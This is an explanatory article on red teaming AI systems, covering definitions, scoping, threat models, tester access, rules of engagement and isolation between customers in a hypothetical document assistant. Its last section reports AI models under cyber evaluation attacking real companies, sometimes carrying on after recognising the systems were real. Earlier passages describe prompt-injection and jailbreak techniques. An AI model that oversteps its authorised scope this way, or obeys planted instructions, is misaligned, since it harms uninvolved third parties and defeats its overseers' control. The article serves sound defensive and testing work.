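# Red teaming of AI systems: scope, team composition and testing of isolation between customers

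## What is red teaming of an AI system?

Red teaming an AI system means having people or programs try to make it fail, so that its owners learn of its flaws before anyone else finds them. The testers may play an adversary who wants to steal data or get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. They may also play an ordinary user who runs into trouble without meaning any harm. In both cases, the organisers decide beforehand what counts as a failure and what the testers may access or change.

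### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal use of the phrase "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, when a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States.

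The National Security Agency brought the method to computers in the 1980s. Independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems and reported what needed repair. After September 2001 the practice spread through US agencies, and teams also tested the physical security of buildings and sent staff deceptive emails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines the term in this older sense. Its glossary entry for *red team* describes a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an enterprise in order to improve its defences.

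A few specialists were attacking machine-learning systems in this way well before chatbots became popular. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, a hacker community concerned with AI security, reports that Microsoft hired a leader for its AI red team in 2020. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

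That changed in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where the public could attack language models from eight developers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them. The slides of *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* report slightly fewer messages than that title. They count 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations from 2,244 people, an average of about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation. One of the 20 challenges was to get a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret, and Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a contestant who succeeded.

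The White House, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), took the event to show that a cybersecurity method could work at scale on AI. CyberScoop, a security news site, was less enthusiastic, calling the discipline "essentially undefined" and reporting that it had few standards.

### The official definitions

Two months after DEF CON, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often carried out with the developers and under controlled conditions. Its examples ranged from discriminatory outputs to the risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this definition is much broader than the security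 sense of the term, since it includes flaws unrelated to security and testing that involves no attack.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). As of March 2026, NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still used the first sentence of the order's definition word for word. The entry leaves out the second sentence, which gives examples, so readers learn that red teams look for flaws but not which ones.

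Official documents also disagree about who can be a red team. *AI Red Teaming*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the term to mean "third-party safety and security evaluation", which, read literally, excludes a company's own staff. NIST's 2025 report on a pilot programme for testing AI applications reserves the term for human testers who try to make an application break its guardrails, the rules on what it should tell a user and what it should withhold. Yet NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI had already listed teams in which an AI system does part of the attacking. Anyone who reads that a product "has undergone red teaming" therefore has to find out what the testers did.

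The government has since renewed its interest in testing, but on a voluntary basis. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 on the review of new models. The order relies on developers' cooperation and may not be read as creating a mandatory licensing scheme.

### An example: the document assistant

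A provider might sell companies an assistant that answers employees' questions from each company's own files. Its customers might include a law firm and a building contractor that one of the firm's clients is suing.

The provider runs a shared service, in which both customers use the same set of servers and the same language model. Each customer has a separate space within the service, called a tenant, which holds its accounts, files and past conversations.

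The provider has not trained the model on either company's files. When a lawyer asks for the deadline in a contract, the service searches a document store for passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, along with the question and the provider's standing instructions. This step is called retrieval, and the model writes its answer from this input. A moment later, the same model may be answering the contractor's question using the contractor's passages. The separation between the two companies depends mostly on ordinary software around the model: the login, the label showing which tenant sent each request, and the filter that limits the search to that tenant's files.

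Tenant isolation means that no tenant can read, change or disturb what belongs to another. If a site manager at the contractor asks about the lawsuit and gets a paragraph from the law firm's strategy memo, isolation has failed, even if he meant no harm. It has also failed if the contractor can change the answers the lawyers get, or overload the servers so that the lawyers get no answers.

Another kind of attack, prompt injection, places text in the input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It can work because a language model receives instructions and source material as one run of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to follow and which only to read. The attacker does not need an account. For example, the contractor could send the law firm a letter containing an instruction to the assistant. The firm files the letter, retrieval fetches it weeks later in response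 to a routine question, and the model may follow the instruction.

The resulting damage depends on what the assistant can do besides answer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a company assistant that can read and send email and has access to private company data. Hidden instructions in a message could lead this assistant to collect the data and email it to the attacker.

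### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Several other kinds of test overlap with red teaming, and buyers of AI products easily confuse them. Each would reveal something different about the document assistant.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system and show which weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The tester might log in as the contractor and discover that the download page returns any file whose number she enters, including the law firm's files. No language model is involved. Penetration testing overlaps with red teaming, since one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry also has testers mimic real-world attacks. The clearest difference is that a penetration tester starts from a system and looks for weaknesses in it, whereas a red team in the security sense starts from an adversary and its goals. NIST's *red team exercise*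 entry accordingly makes the organisation's missions and business processes the target, so the team can get in through any weak point, including employees.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Running one on the document assistant might show that a new version of the model misreads dates in scanned invoices more often than the old version did. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison. But they cannot adapt, as CSET notes of tools built this way, whereas a person who gets a refusal can rephrase and try again over several turns.

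NIST's pilot programme offers a rare direct comparison between benchmark testing with fixed prompts and red teaming. Annotators scored three applications after each, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 under red teaming, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.74. The evidence is limited, because each application faced only three to eight fixed prompts and the annotators answered partly different questions in the two modes. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of using a benchmark score to predict what a red team will find, or the reverse.

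An auditor compares a system, and the records about it, with a stated standard. In the document assistant, she might find that the provider promises to delete a departing customer's files within thirty days but keeps them in backups for a year. An attack would probably never reveal this. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one can reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. The warning is plausible, because engineers who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about the part of the system that worries them, which is the part a red team most needs to hear about.

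A red team could find any of these faults if it happened to look for them. Its more distinctive contribution would be to catch problems like the contractor's letter, where every component works as designed and the failure appears only when somebody thinks like the opposing side in a lawsuit.

### Testing the model and testing the system

The letter also shows why it matters which parts of the system the testers work with. In model-level testing, they work with the language model alone. They can give it a passage that contains a planted instruction and count how often it follows that instruction, without needing customers, a document store or a login page. In system-level testing, they work with the whole product, including its data, tools, accounts and servers. This lets them check whether the letter gets into the store, whether the search fetches it, and what the assistant can do once the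 model has followed the instruction.

Majumdar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "micro-level" and "macro-level" red teaming, but their macro level is wider. It covers a product's whole life, from the decision to build it to its retirement, and the team would also question whether the company needs an AI system for the task. They also argue that current practice has narrowed to red teaming models.

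A product can leak data even if its model resists every planted instruction in a laboratory, because a broken search filter can give the model the wrong company's passages. A model that is easily fooled may also do little harm in a product that gives it nothing sensitive to read and no way to send anything out. For isolation between customers, the choice between testing the model and testing the whole product is close to decisive. Separate customers exist only once someone has built accounts and storage around the model, so a test of the model alone cannot establish whether one customer can reach another's files.

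### Why one word covers such different work

Security specialists brought the term "red teaming" from their own field, where it meant breaking in. Chatbot developers then borrowed it for the effort to coax a model into producing text that it should not produce. By the time of the 2023 order, the term as used in AI had come to include any programme that lets users hunt for prompts that lead to bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023). CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* calls the AI definition "fuzzier" than the one in cybersecurity.

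The AI field borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security, which was natural enough. With a language model, testing security and testing the model's behavior look similar on the surface, because in both the tester types a prompt, reads the reply and types again. The DEF CON challenge involving a credit card number could count as either, since the contestant obtained the secret through conversation alone.

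The two jobs differ in what counts as a failure and who is assumed to cause it. CSET's survey of red-teaming tools contrasts two cases. In one, an attacker plants hidden instructions to get at a company's data. In the other, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who asked in good faith, acts on it and is fined. Both are proper subjects for a red team, but the first requires testers who understand permissions and the second requires testers who know some law. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and found goals as specific as risks to national security and as broad as "harmful" behaviour in general. Broad goals were more common.

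The difference matters in practice for the document assistant. Suppose the contractor's site manager asks his question and receives a polite, accurate answer that quotes the law firm's memo. A team that grades outputs for harmful content would probably pass it, because the text is neither offensive nor false. To notice the problem, a tester has to know that the memo belongs to the law firm.

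## How is the scope of an exercise decided?

The organisers of an exercise set its scope by deciding in advance which version of which product the team will attack, which harms count, whom the testers will pretend to be, which routes they may try, and what result counts as a success. These decisions largely determine whether a tester who sees a memo can tell whose it is. If the organisers leave one of them open, the testers will make it themselves, often in favour of whatever is easiest to attack.

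The version matters because products like the document assistant change often. Its provider might switch to a newer language model in March and let the assistant send email in May. A customer could then learn little from a March test about what a planted instruction could do in June. The choice of actor matters just as much. A site manager at the contractor with a valid account can upload files and ask questions, while an outsider may only be able to post a letter to the law firm.

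### What a threat model does

Security specialists call the resulting description a threat model, meaning a statement of who might cause harm, how, to whom, and with what effect. According to CSET, the threat model determines which tests are in scope and how the team should judge what the system does, including whether one customer's access to another's files counts as a harm.

CSET explains the first job by comparing red teaming to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault gives them personnel files. Lockpicks might even spoil the second test by making the staff suspicious. A vault that withstands lockpicks could still be opened by an employee who has been tricked, and the first test doesn't measure that risk.

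A team can also narrow its threat model unintentionally through its choice of software. CSET's survey covered 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could test a target directly. Garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, comes with ready-made tests that centre on prompt injection. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, can support many kinds of test, but the team has to bring its own data and write its own code. A provider that runs only Garak on the document assistant has carried out a prompt-injection exercise, even if its managers asked for something broader.

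### The parts of an attack

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. The team's own scheme for describing attacks appears in a paper by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They call the scheme an ontology, and it has five main parts:

- **System:** the model or complete application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
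- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** a tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method used in that stage, and a procedure is the list of steps someone would need to repeat it. Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks on computer systems and on AI.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
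- **Impact:** what happens as a result, such as stolen data or harmful content.

The paper applies the scheme to an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with hidden instructions that tell the assistant (the system) to show the user a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection through outside content, and the weakness is that the model has trouble separating instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware.

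Distinguishing weakness from impact is useful because one attack may exploit several weaknesses and do several kinds of damage, and a single weakness may need more than one repair. In one operation, Microsoft's testers worked with a model that accepts images as well as text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity but often complied when the testers wrote the request on top of an image. The team recorded the impact as illegal content and the weakness as insufficient safety training. An engineer who heard only about the impact might add a filter for typed requests, which would not stop requests written on images.

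The scheme has a separate entry for the attacker but none for the victim, which matters for shared services. In the email example the omission doesn't matter, because the person using the assistant is also the person harmed. In the document assistant, the contractor's site manager may be using the product without trouble while the harm falls on a law firm that is not part of the conversation. An organiser can include the law firm under the impact, but nothing in the scheme prompts her to do so. CSET's template for threat models also has no column for the victim, though it has columns for the system, its privileges, the human actors, the vulnerability, the downstream impacts and a possible defence.

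### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with impact, even though it comes last in the ontology. They have found that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack. The team first asks what could go wrong in the world, then works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it.

They suggest two questions for finding the impacts. One is what the system can do. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which turns data into strings of ordinary characters, so an attacker can hide instructions that way. A smaller model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it for this attack would probably waste the team's time. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were also generally better at following users' instructions, which may make it easier for users to get around their safety training.

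The scope also depends on where people will use the system. The same language model can help a novelist with a plot or summarise patients' medical records, where a mistake could do far more damage.

For the document assistant, a team might start with the impact "the contractor reads the law firm's strategy memo" and list the ways it could happen:

- The search filter fails, and retrieval fetches passages from both companies' files.
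- The service attaches the wrong tenant's label to a request.
- The download page hands over any file whose number the user enters.
- The contractor's letter makes the law firm's assistant send the memo out.

Only the last of these involves manipulating the language model. A team that started from prompt injection would find it and might never look at the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly warn that a team testing a real product will probably miss important vulnerabilities if it ignores databases, input filters and other components outside the model. In one of their own operations, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, used prompt injection to have the system write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

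Starting from impacts requires someone to think of them first, which Bullwinkel and colleagues concede is often difficult. Microsoft's later experience supports this. In April 2025 the company published a list of ways AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) can fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), a year of red teaming then confirmed some of the predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated.

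The update adds seven categories. Several concern instructions that reach an agent through outside plugins, through images on a screen or from other agents. Two seem especially relevant to the document assistant:

- **Session context contamination:** an attacker introduces material early in a session that skews later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
- **Capability disclosure:** an agent reveals how it works, for instance by naming its tools or describing the structure of its instructions. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on details of this kind, and often the testers only had to ask for them.

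Microsoft tells red teams to treat all seven categories as mandatory, but it tells builders that the list is a tool for threat modelling and "not a compliance checklist". The two pieces of advice are compatible if a team uses impacts to set the scope and then checks the list for attack routes it has missed. The list could not set the scope by itself, because its categories describe how an attack works, and a team could test every one of them inside a single customer's account. Microsoft also reports frequencies only in words such as "high" and "very high", which makes it hard to judge how much weight each category deserves.

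### What Microsoft's team has tested

In 2021 Microsoft's red team worked mainly on application security. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team increasingly looked for what the company calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm, as language models improved and Microsoft put them into its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. The team also continued its security work, including tests for stolen data and leaked credentials. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

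The pace has risen since then. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports 67 operations in 2024. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 100 in 2025, 1.5 times the year before, which is consistent with DIGIT's figure. The 2024 figure is a little surprising given the earlier total of just over 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Either most of that work took place in 2024 or the company changed how it counts. If the first is true, the paper's lessons come mostly from a short period and one generation of products.

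The scope has widened again. Microsoft's new threat modelling for agents covers the misuse of tools, agents that gain permissions they should not have, and false information planted in an agent's memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the method. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* described red teaming as having expanded beyond prompt injection and content safety to include harms in many languages and abuse specific to particular professions. The company is recruiting outside specialists for some of this work.

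Even a team of this size cannot test everything. Microsoft conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods for reviews and operations do not match exactly, and one operation can cover several products, but it seems clear that most releases did not get an operation of their own. Microsoft reserves its red team for "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". The first decision about scope is therefore whether a product gets a red team at all. An assistant that uses a well-known model to search documents might not seem novel, even though a leak between two of its customers could be very serious.

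### How clearly others define their scope

Feffer and colleagues looked at how other organisations make these decisions, using published reports and news stories about six exercises. Five were companies' tests of their own systems (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's early language model Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2), and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON. For each exercise they asked how the organisers defined red teaming, what they tested and for which risks, who did the testing, and what resulted. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the public comments NIST had received on the subject.

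Most of these exercises had broad goals because nobody can map everything that might go wrong with a language model. The developers left testers free to choose what to look for, hoping they would find a variety of harms, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind because it was easy to produce. Precise instructions also have a drawback, since they steer testers towards problems the organisers have already thought of.

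Working in rounds can ease this trade-off. Microsoft and OpenAI used early results on Bing Chat and GPT-4 to choose which risks to examine more closely. The other four exercises had a single round, so goals that started out vague were never made more specific.

Despite its loose scope, every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None of the developers decided against releasing their model, and without a published threshold for acceptable risk, outsiders can hardly tell whether that was right. An important, acknowledged limit of the study is that it relies on what organisations chose to disclose. A company may have had a precise internal scope and published only a loose summary.

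Feffer and colleagues also found an imbalance in their survey between harms that people may reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech, and those that nobody would accept in any context, such as the disclosure of private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with the first kind, 19 only with the second, 14 with both and two with neither. Leaking the law firm's memo to the contractor is a harm of the second kind, because nobody needs a content policy to see that the contractor should not have it. The survey's search terms included "jailbreak", which probably tilted the sample towards harmful text, so the true imbalance may be smaller.

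The papers also differed in what they assumed an attacker can do. Some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the model's training. Neither assumption quite fits the document assistant, because the contractor has no access to the model's training but can upload files and send letters as well as type prompts.

### Questions to ask before, during and after

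To make future exercises more precise, Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions in three phases.

Most of the scoping happens before the exercise. The organisers should state which version they are testing, which safeguards are in place, and whether the product is on sale. They should name the vulnerability they are looking for, explain why they chose it over others, and say how much risk they would accept. They also need criteria for success and should consider whether someone else could reproduce the exercise. At this stage they should also choose the testers and consider what blind spots that choice may create.

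During the exercise, the main question is whether the testers have similar resources to the adversary they are imitating. A determined rival in a lawsuit might spend months attacking the document assistant, so a team with two afternoons would not imitate that rival well. Other questions cover the testers' instructions, methods, access and automated tools.

Afterwards, the organisers should record what the exercise cost, whether it met its criteria and who may read the report. They should also name the person responsible for each repair and say how they will check that it works.

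The question bank is meant as a starting point, and its evaluation is left to later research, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use it find more problems. Like the exercises it came from, it focuses on the model when describing what is under test. Most of its questions on that subject are about a model and its safeguards, and none are about who else shares the system. A provider could answer every question carefully and still leave its other customers out of the exercise.

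### Two scopes for the document assistant

The provider of the document assistant could commission two quite different exercises before the same release. Each column below would fit on one page.

| Decision | Content-safety exercise | Security exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the assistant gives employees harmful or dangerously wrong answers | Find out whether anyone can use the service to read, change or disrupt what belongs to another customer |
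| Version | The March release, with its standing instructions and content filters | The March release, with its login, document store, search filter and download page |
| Test data | One invented company with 300 files | Two invented companies on the same servers: a law firm with a strategy memo and the contractor its client is suing |
| Harms | Abusive or discriminatory answers; made-up contract terms; help with fraud | The contractor obtains any part of the law firm's files, changes its answers or stops it from getting answers |
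| Actors | An employee who asks in good faith; an employee who tries to provoke a bad answer | A site manager with an ordinary account at the contractor; an outsider who can only send the law firm a letter |
| Routes | Typed questions; long conversations; misleading passages in the company's own files | Typed questions; altered requests to the service; uploaded files; instructions planted in a letter |
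| Success | Two reviewers agree that an answer breaks the written content policy | Testers cause one of the listed harms to the law firm's test account and can repeat it |
| Outside the scope | Accounts, servers and storage | Real customers' data; the tone and general accuracy of answers |

The content-safety scope is reasonable. It specifies a definite version, two plausible actors and a clear test for success, and it could well find faults that would embarrass the provider. But it can't test isolation between customers, because only the security scope includes a second customer. The content-safety test environment holds only one company's data, so even if the search filter failed completely, every passage the assistant retrieved would still belong to the right tenant. Adding testers or time would not expose the fault.

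The security scope also misses some failures. Its testers would ignore an invented contract deadline, although a lawyer who relied on one could harm her client. A provider that can run only one exercise has to decide which kind of failure would be worse. It should also tell customers which scope it chose, because "we red-teamed the March release" would be true of either.

### What the law requires

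Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The testing must aim to identify and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. Developers must also evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods. These duties have applied since August 2025.

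A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code appears to be influencing how companies define the scope of their exercises. Microsoft revised its rules for advanced models in early 2026, partly to match new regulation, and clarified how it tracks manipulation and loss of control.

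The developer still makes most of the decisions in the table above. The law determines who must test and requires the testing to be adversarial and documented, and the code adds a minimum list of harms. The developer largely chooses which attackers to imitate, which routes to try and how long to test, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The more important limit for the document assistant is that Article 55 concerns the model. The company that developed the language model must do the adversarial testing, and a provider that only builds a product on it would not normally have to do any under this article. The model's developer could comply in full even if nobody had ever logged in as the contractor and looked for the law firm's files.

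The EU's data protection law comes closer. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. That would cover many of the files in the assistant's document store, but the article does not specify a testing method or mention attacks between customers. Explicit requirements to attack one customer's space from another's come from cloud security rules. A provider not covered by those rules has to choose to include the second customer in the scope.

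## What access do testers get, and what keeps a test within bounds?

Once a provider includes a second customer in the scope, it has to decide what access to give the testers. They could get the language model alone, an unfinished version of the product or an ordinary customer's login, and each would lead them to different faults. Access also creates risk, because a tester who gets past a live service's safeguards may reach the data of someone who never agreed to the test.

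### Four levels of access

A mitigation is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sorts the versions of a model that a developer can give outside testers by how many mitigations are already in place.

Some testers get an unreleased model with no mitigations. They can learn what it can do before the developer has taught it to refuse anything, which helps the developer decide what to fix first. But the model also lacks post-training, the later training that makes a model good at following instructions. This makes it harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do.

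A model with partial mitigations might refuse dangerous requests but have no filter checking its answers. Testers can measure its refusals and examine abilities it gained in post-training. They can't tell how safe the product will be, because its other defences don't exist yet.

Testers given a pre-release version with full mitigations can attack the filters as well as the model. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got around its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A pre-release version may still lack the systems that detect abuse and enforce the provider's policies once real users arrive. Testers can examine the complete system only after release, when the public is also using it.

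None of the four access levels specifies how many customer accounts testers get, so the document assistant's provider could grant the fullest access and still leave them unable to test isolation between customers.

Cloud companies also have to decide whether to switch off protections for a test. FedRAMP (2022), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has providers let testers past firewalls and other blocking devices during attacks from the public internet. Ory, which sells login services, refuses to make such exceptions. Its customers share many of these protections, and it argues that weakening them would invalidate the test.

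Ory's approach shows what an attacker could do today, while FedRAMP's approach shows whether there is a flaw behind the firewall that a change of settings might expose. FedRAMP's approach seems more useful for testing isolation between customers, because the contractor has a valid account and the firewall mostly lets him in.

### How the set-up steers the findings

The interface affects what testers can try. OpenAI has sometimes given them an API, a connection meant for programs, which lets them send large numbers of automated prompts. At other times, testers have used the ordinary product, which shows them what users will experience, or a feedback platform that displays several answers side by side. A chat window encourages more exploration than a data-labelling screen, which leads testers through set tasks.

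The choice of access could decide the result of a test on the document assistant. A tester using the chat window can ask for the law firm's memo, but she can't change the tenant label on her request unless she has access to the request itself.

Ahmad and colleagues describe giving testers open-ended instructions to find new risks, and specifying subjects and threat models for more structured testing. One new risk OpenAI's outside testers found was that GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testers working only from a checklist of known harms could easily have missed this.

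Testers then have to record what they found. At OpenAI, a record usually includes the prompt and the answer, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. This format makes it easier to turn findings into repeatable tests, but it suits harmful text better than leaks between customers. For a leak, testers would also need to record which account sent the prompt, who owns the leaked passage and which document the search returned. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that documentation will have to change as systems hold longer conversations and use more tools.

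Time limits can cause testers to miss whole classes of failure. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for a set of evaluations that involves at least thousands of simulations. In some of those simulations, models attacked real computer systems by mistake, usually late in the run and often after hundreds of steps. A team that ended every run after 50 steps would probably have missed these attacks.

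### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and whom they must tell. FedRAMP requires a test plan that lists the start and end time of each test period, with a technical contact and a backup for every subsystem the test may affect. The agreement must also specify who calls whom if something goes wrong, and a government official must approve it before testing begins. Testers must report critical vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them.

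The agreement for the document assistant might name two invented customers as the only authorised targets and allow attacks on weekday evenings for two weeks. It could require testers to stop if the service slows down for anyone else, or if they see a file that belongs to neither test customer. These stop conditions are especially important on shared servers, where a successful attack can reach a real customer as easily as an invented one.

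The testers also need instructions for handling what they find. FedRAMP requires them to describe how they will store and transmit evidence, and to mask sensitive data in the report so that readers cannot recover it. If they trick employees into revealing passwords, they must destroy the passwords afterwards and report only job roles or totals, not individual names.

The provider can give permission only for what it controls. The document assistant might run on rented servers and use another company's language model, and an attack on the assistant could disturb both. FedRAMP makes the provider responsible for getting approval from hosting companies, internet providers and anyone else the test may affect. Large cloud companies publish standing rules so that they don't have to negotiate each test.

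### What Microsoft and AWS allow

Microsoft's rules of engagement cover its cloud and AI services but exclude LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own reporting processes. Microsoft says it has not required advance approval for penetration tests on its Azure cloud since June 2017. Amazon Web Services (AWS) spreads its rules over several pages, including guidance for customers and *Vulnerability Reporting*, which is for security researchers.

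| Question | Microsoft, July 2026 | AWS, August 2026, except where noted |
|---|---|---|
| Does a customer need approval? | Not for penetration tests on Azure | Not for penetration tests on its own account's resources; red-team exercises require a request |
| May it test the provider's own services? | Yes, within its own tenant, including attempts to escape shared containers or AI restrictions | No |
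| May it attack a second account of its own? | Yes; Microsoft encourages trial tenants for this purpose | The customer guidance does not address it; researchers may use test accounts they own (2024) |
| What if a tester finds someone else's data? | Stop, tell Microsoft and delete the data | Stop and report it, having accessed no more than the proof requires (2024) |

The difference affects what the document assistant's provider can test. On either cloud, the provider could create two customers inside its product and attack one from the other, because the software is its own. But the files also sit in storage that the cloud company runs for many clients. On Azure, the provider could open two trial tenants and test whether the storage keeps them apart. AWS's guidance for customers rules out testing the services themselves, so the provider would have to rely on AWS's own tests.

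AWS has even stricter rules for some services. It does not support any customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, because of the "inherent risk of damage". The researchers' programme seems to allow more, since researchers can report flaws in AWS and use test accounts they own. A cautious tester would ask AWS before relying on this.

Microsoft doesn't let testers use a vulnerability for anything beyond an initial proof that it exists. A tester who reads a single harmless file in her second tenant has to stop and report it, without learning whether she could have read everything. Ory has a similar rule specifically for flaws between tenants. The restriction protects real customers, but it often prevents an outside tester from showing how large a leak is.

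### AI agents that reached real organisations

All these rules are written for human testers who can read them. But in the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the systems of companies unrelated to the exercise.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the results.

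In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks in order to measure what the models could do. Its prompts told them that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environment. The models then attacked three real organisations:

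- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four separate runs it obtained passwords or similar credentials, along with access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
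- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Representative Casar's office objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's systems would have caught it unprompted.

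The criticism has looked stronger since August, when the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It still believes that cutting off internet access, as intended, would have prevented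 all four incidents.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to its statement, as reported by The News, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during an evaluation, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta did not name the victim.

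In its statement, the company said it was investigating but did not announce any changes to its testing. In a letter about the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked how Meta contains its tests and who authorises weaker safeguards for them.

Irregular says the invented company name matched a real one because of human error. Its staff normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but they missed this little-known web address. The company says a few of its customers' models attacked that address and that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, so Meta's case probably came from the same scenario. Anthropic's other incidents happened in different scenarios, which suggests that the open internet connection was the more general fault.

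Irregular has disabled the affected evaluation and expanded its manual review of what models do. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and it plans to recheck names before each run because people keep registering new web addresses.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept them:

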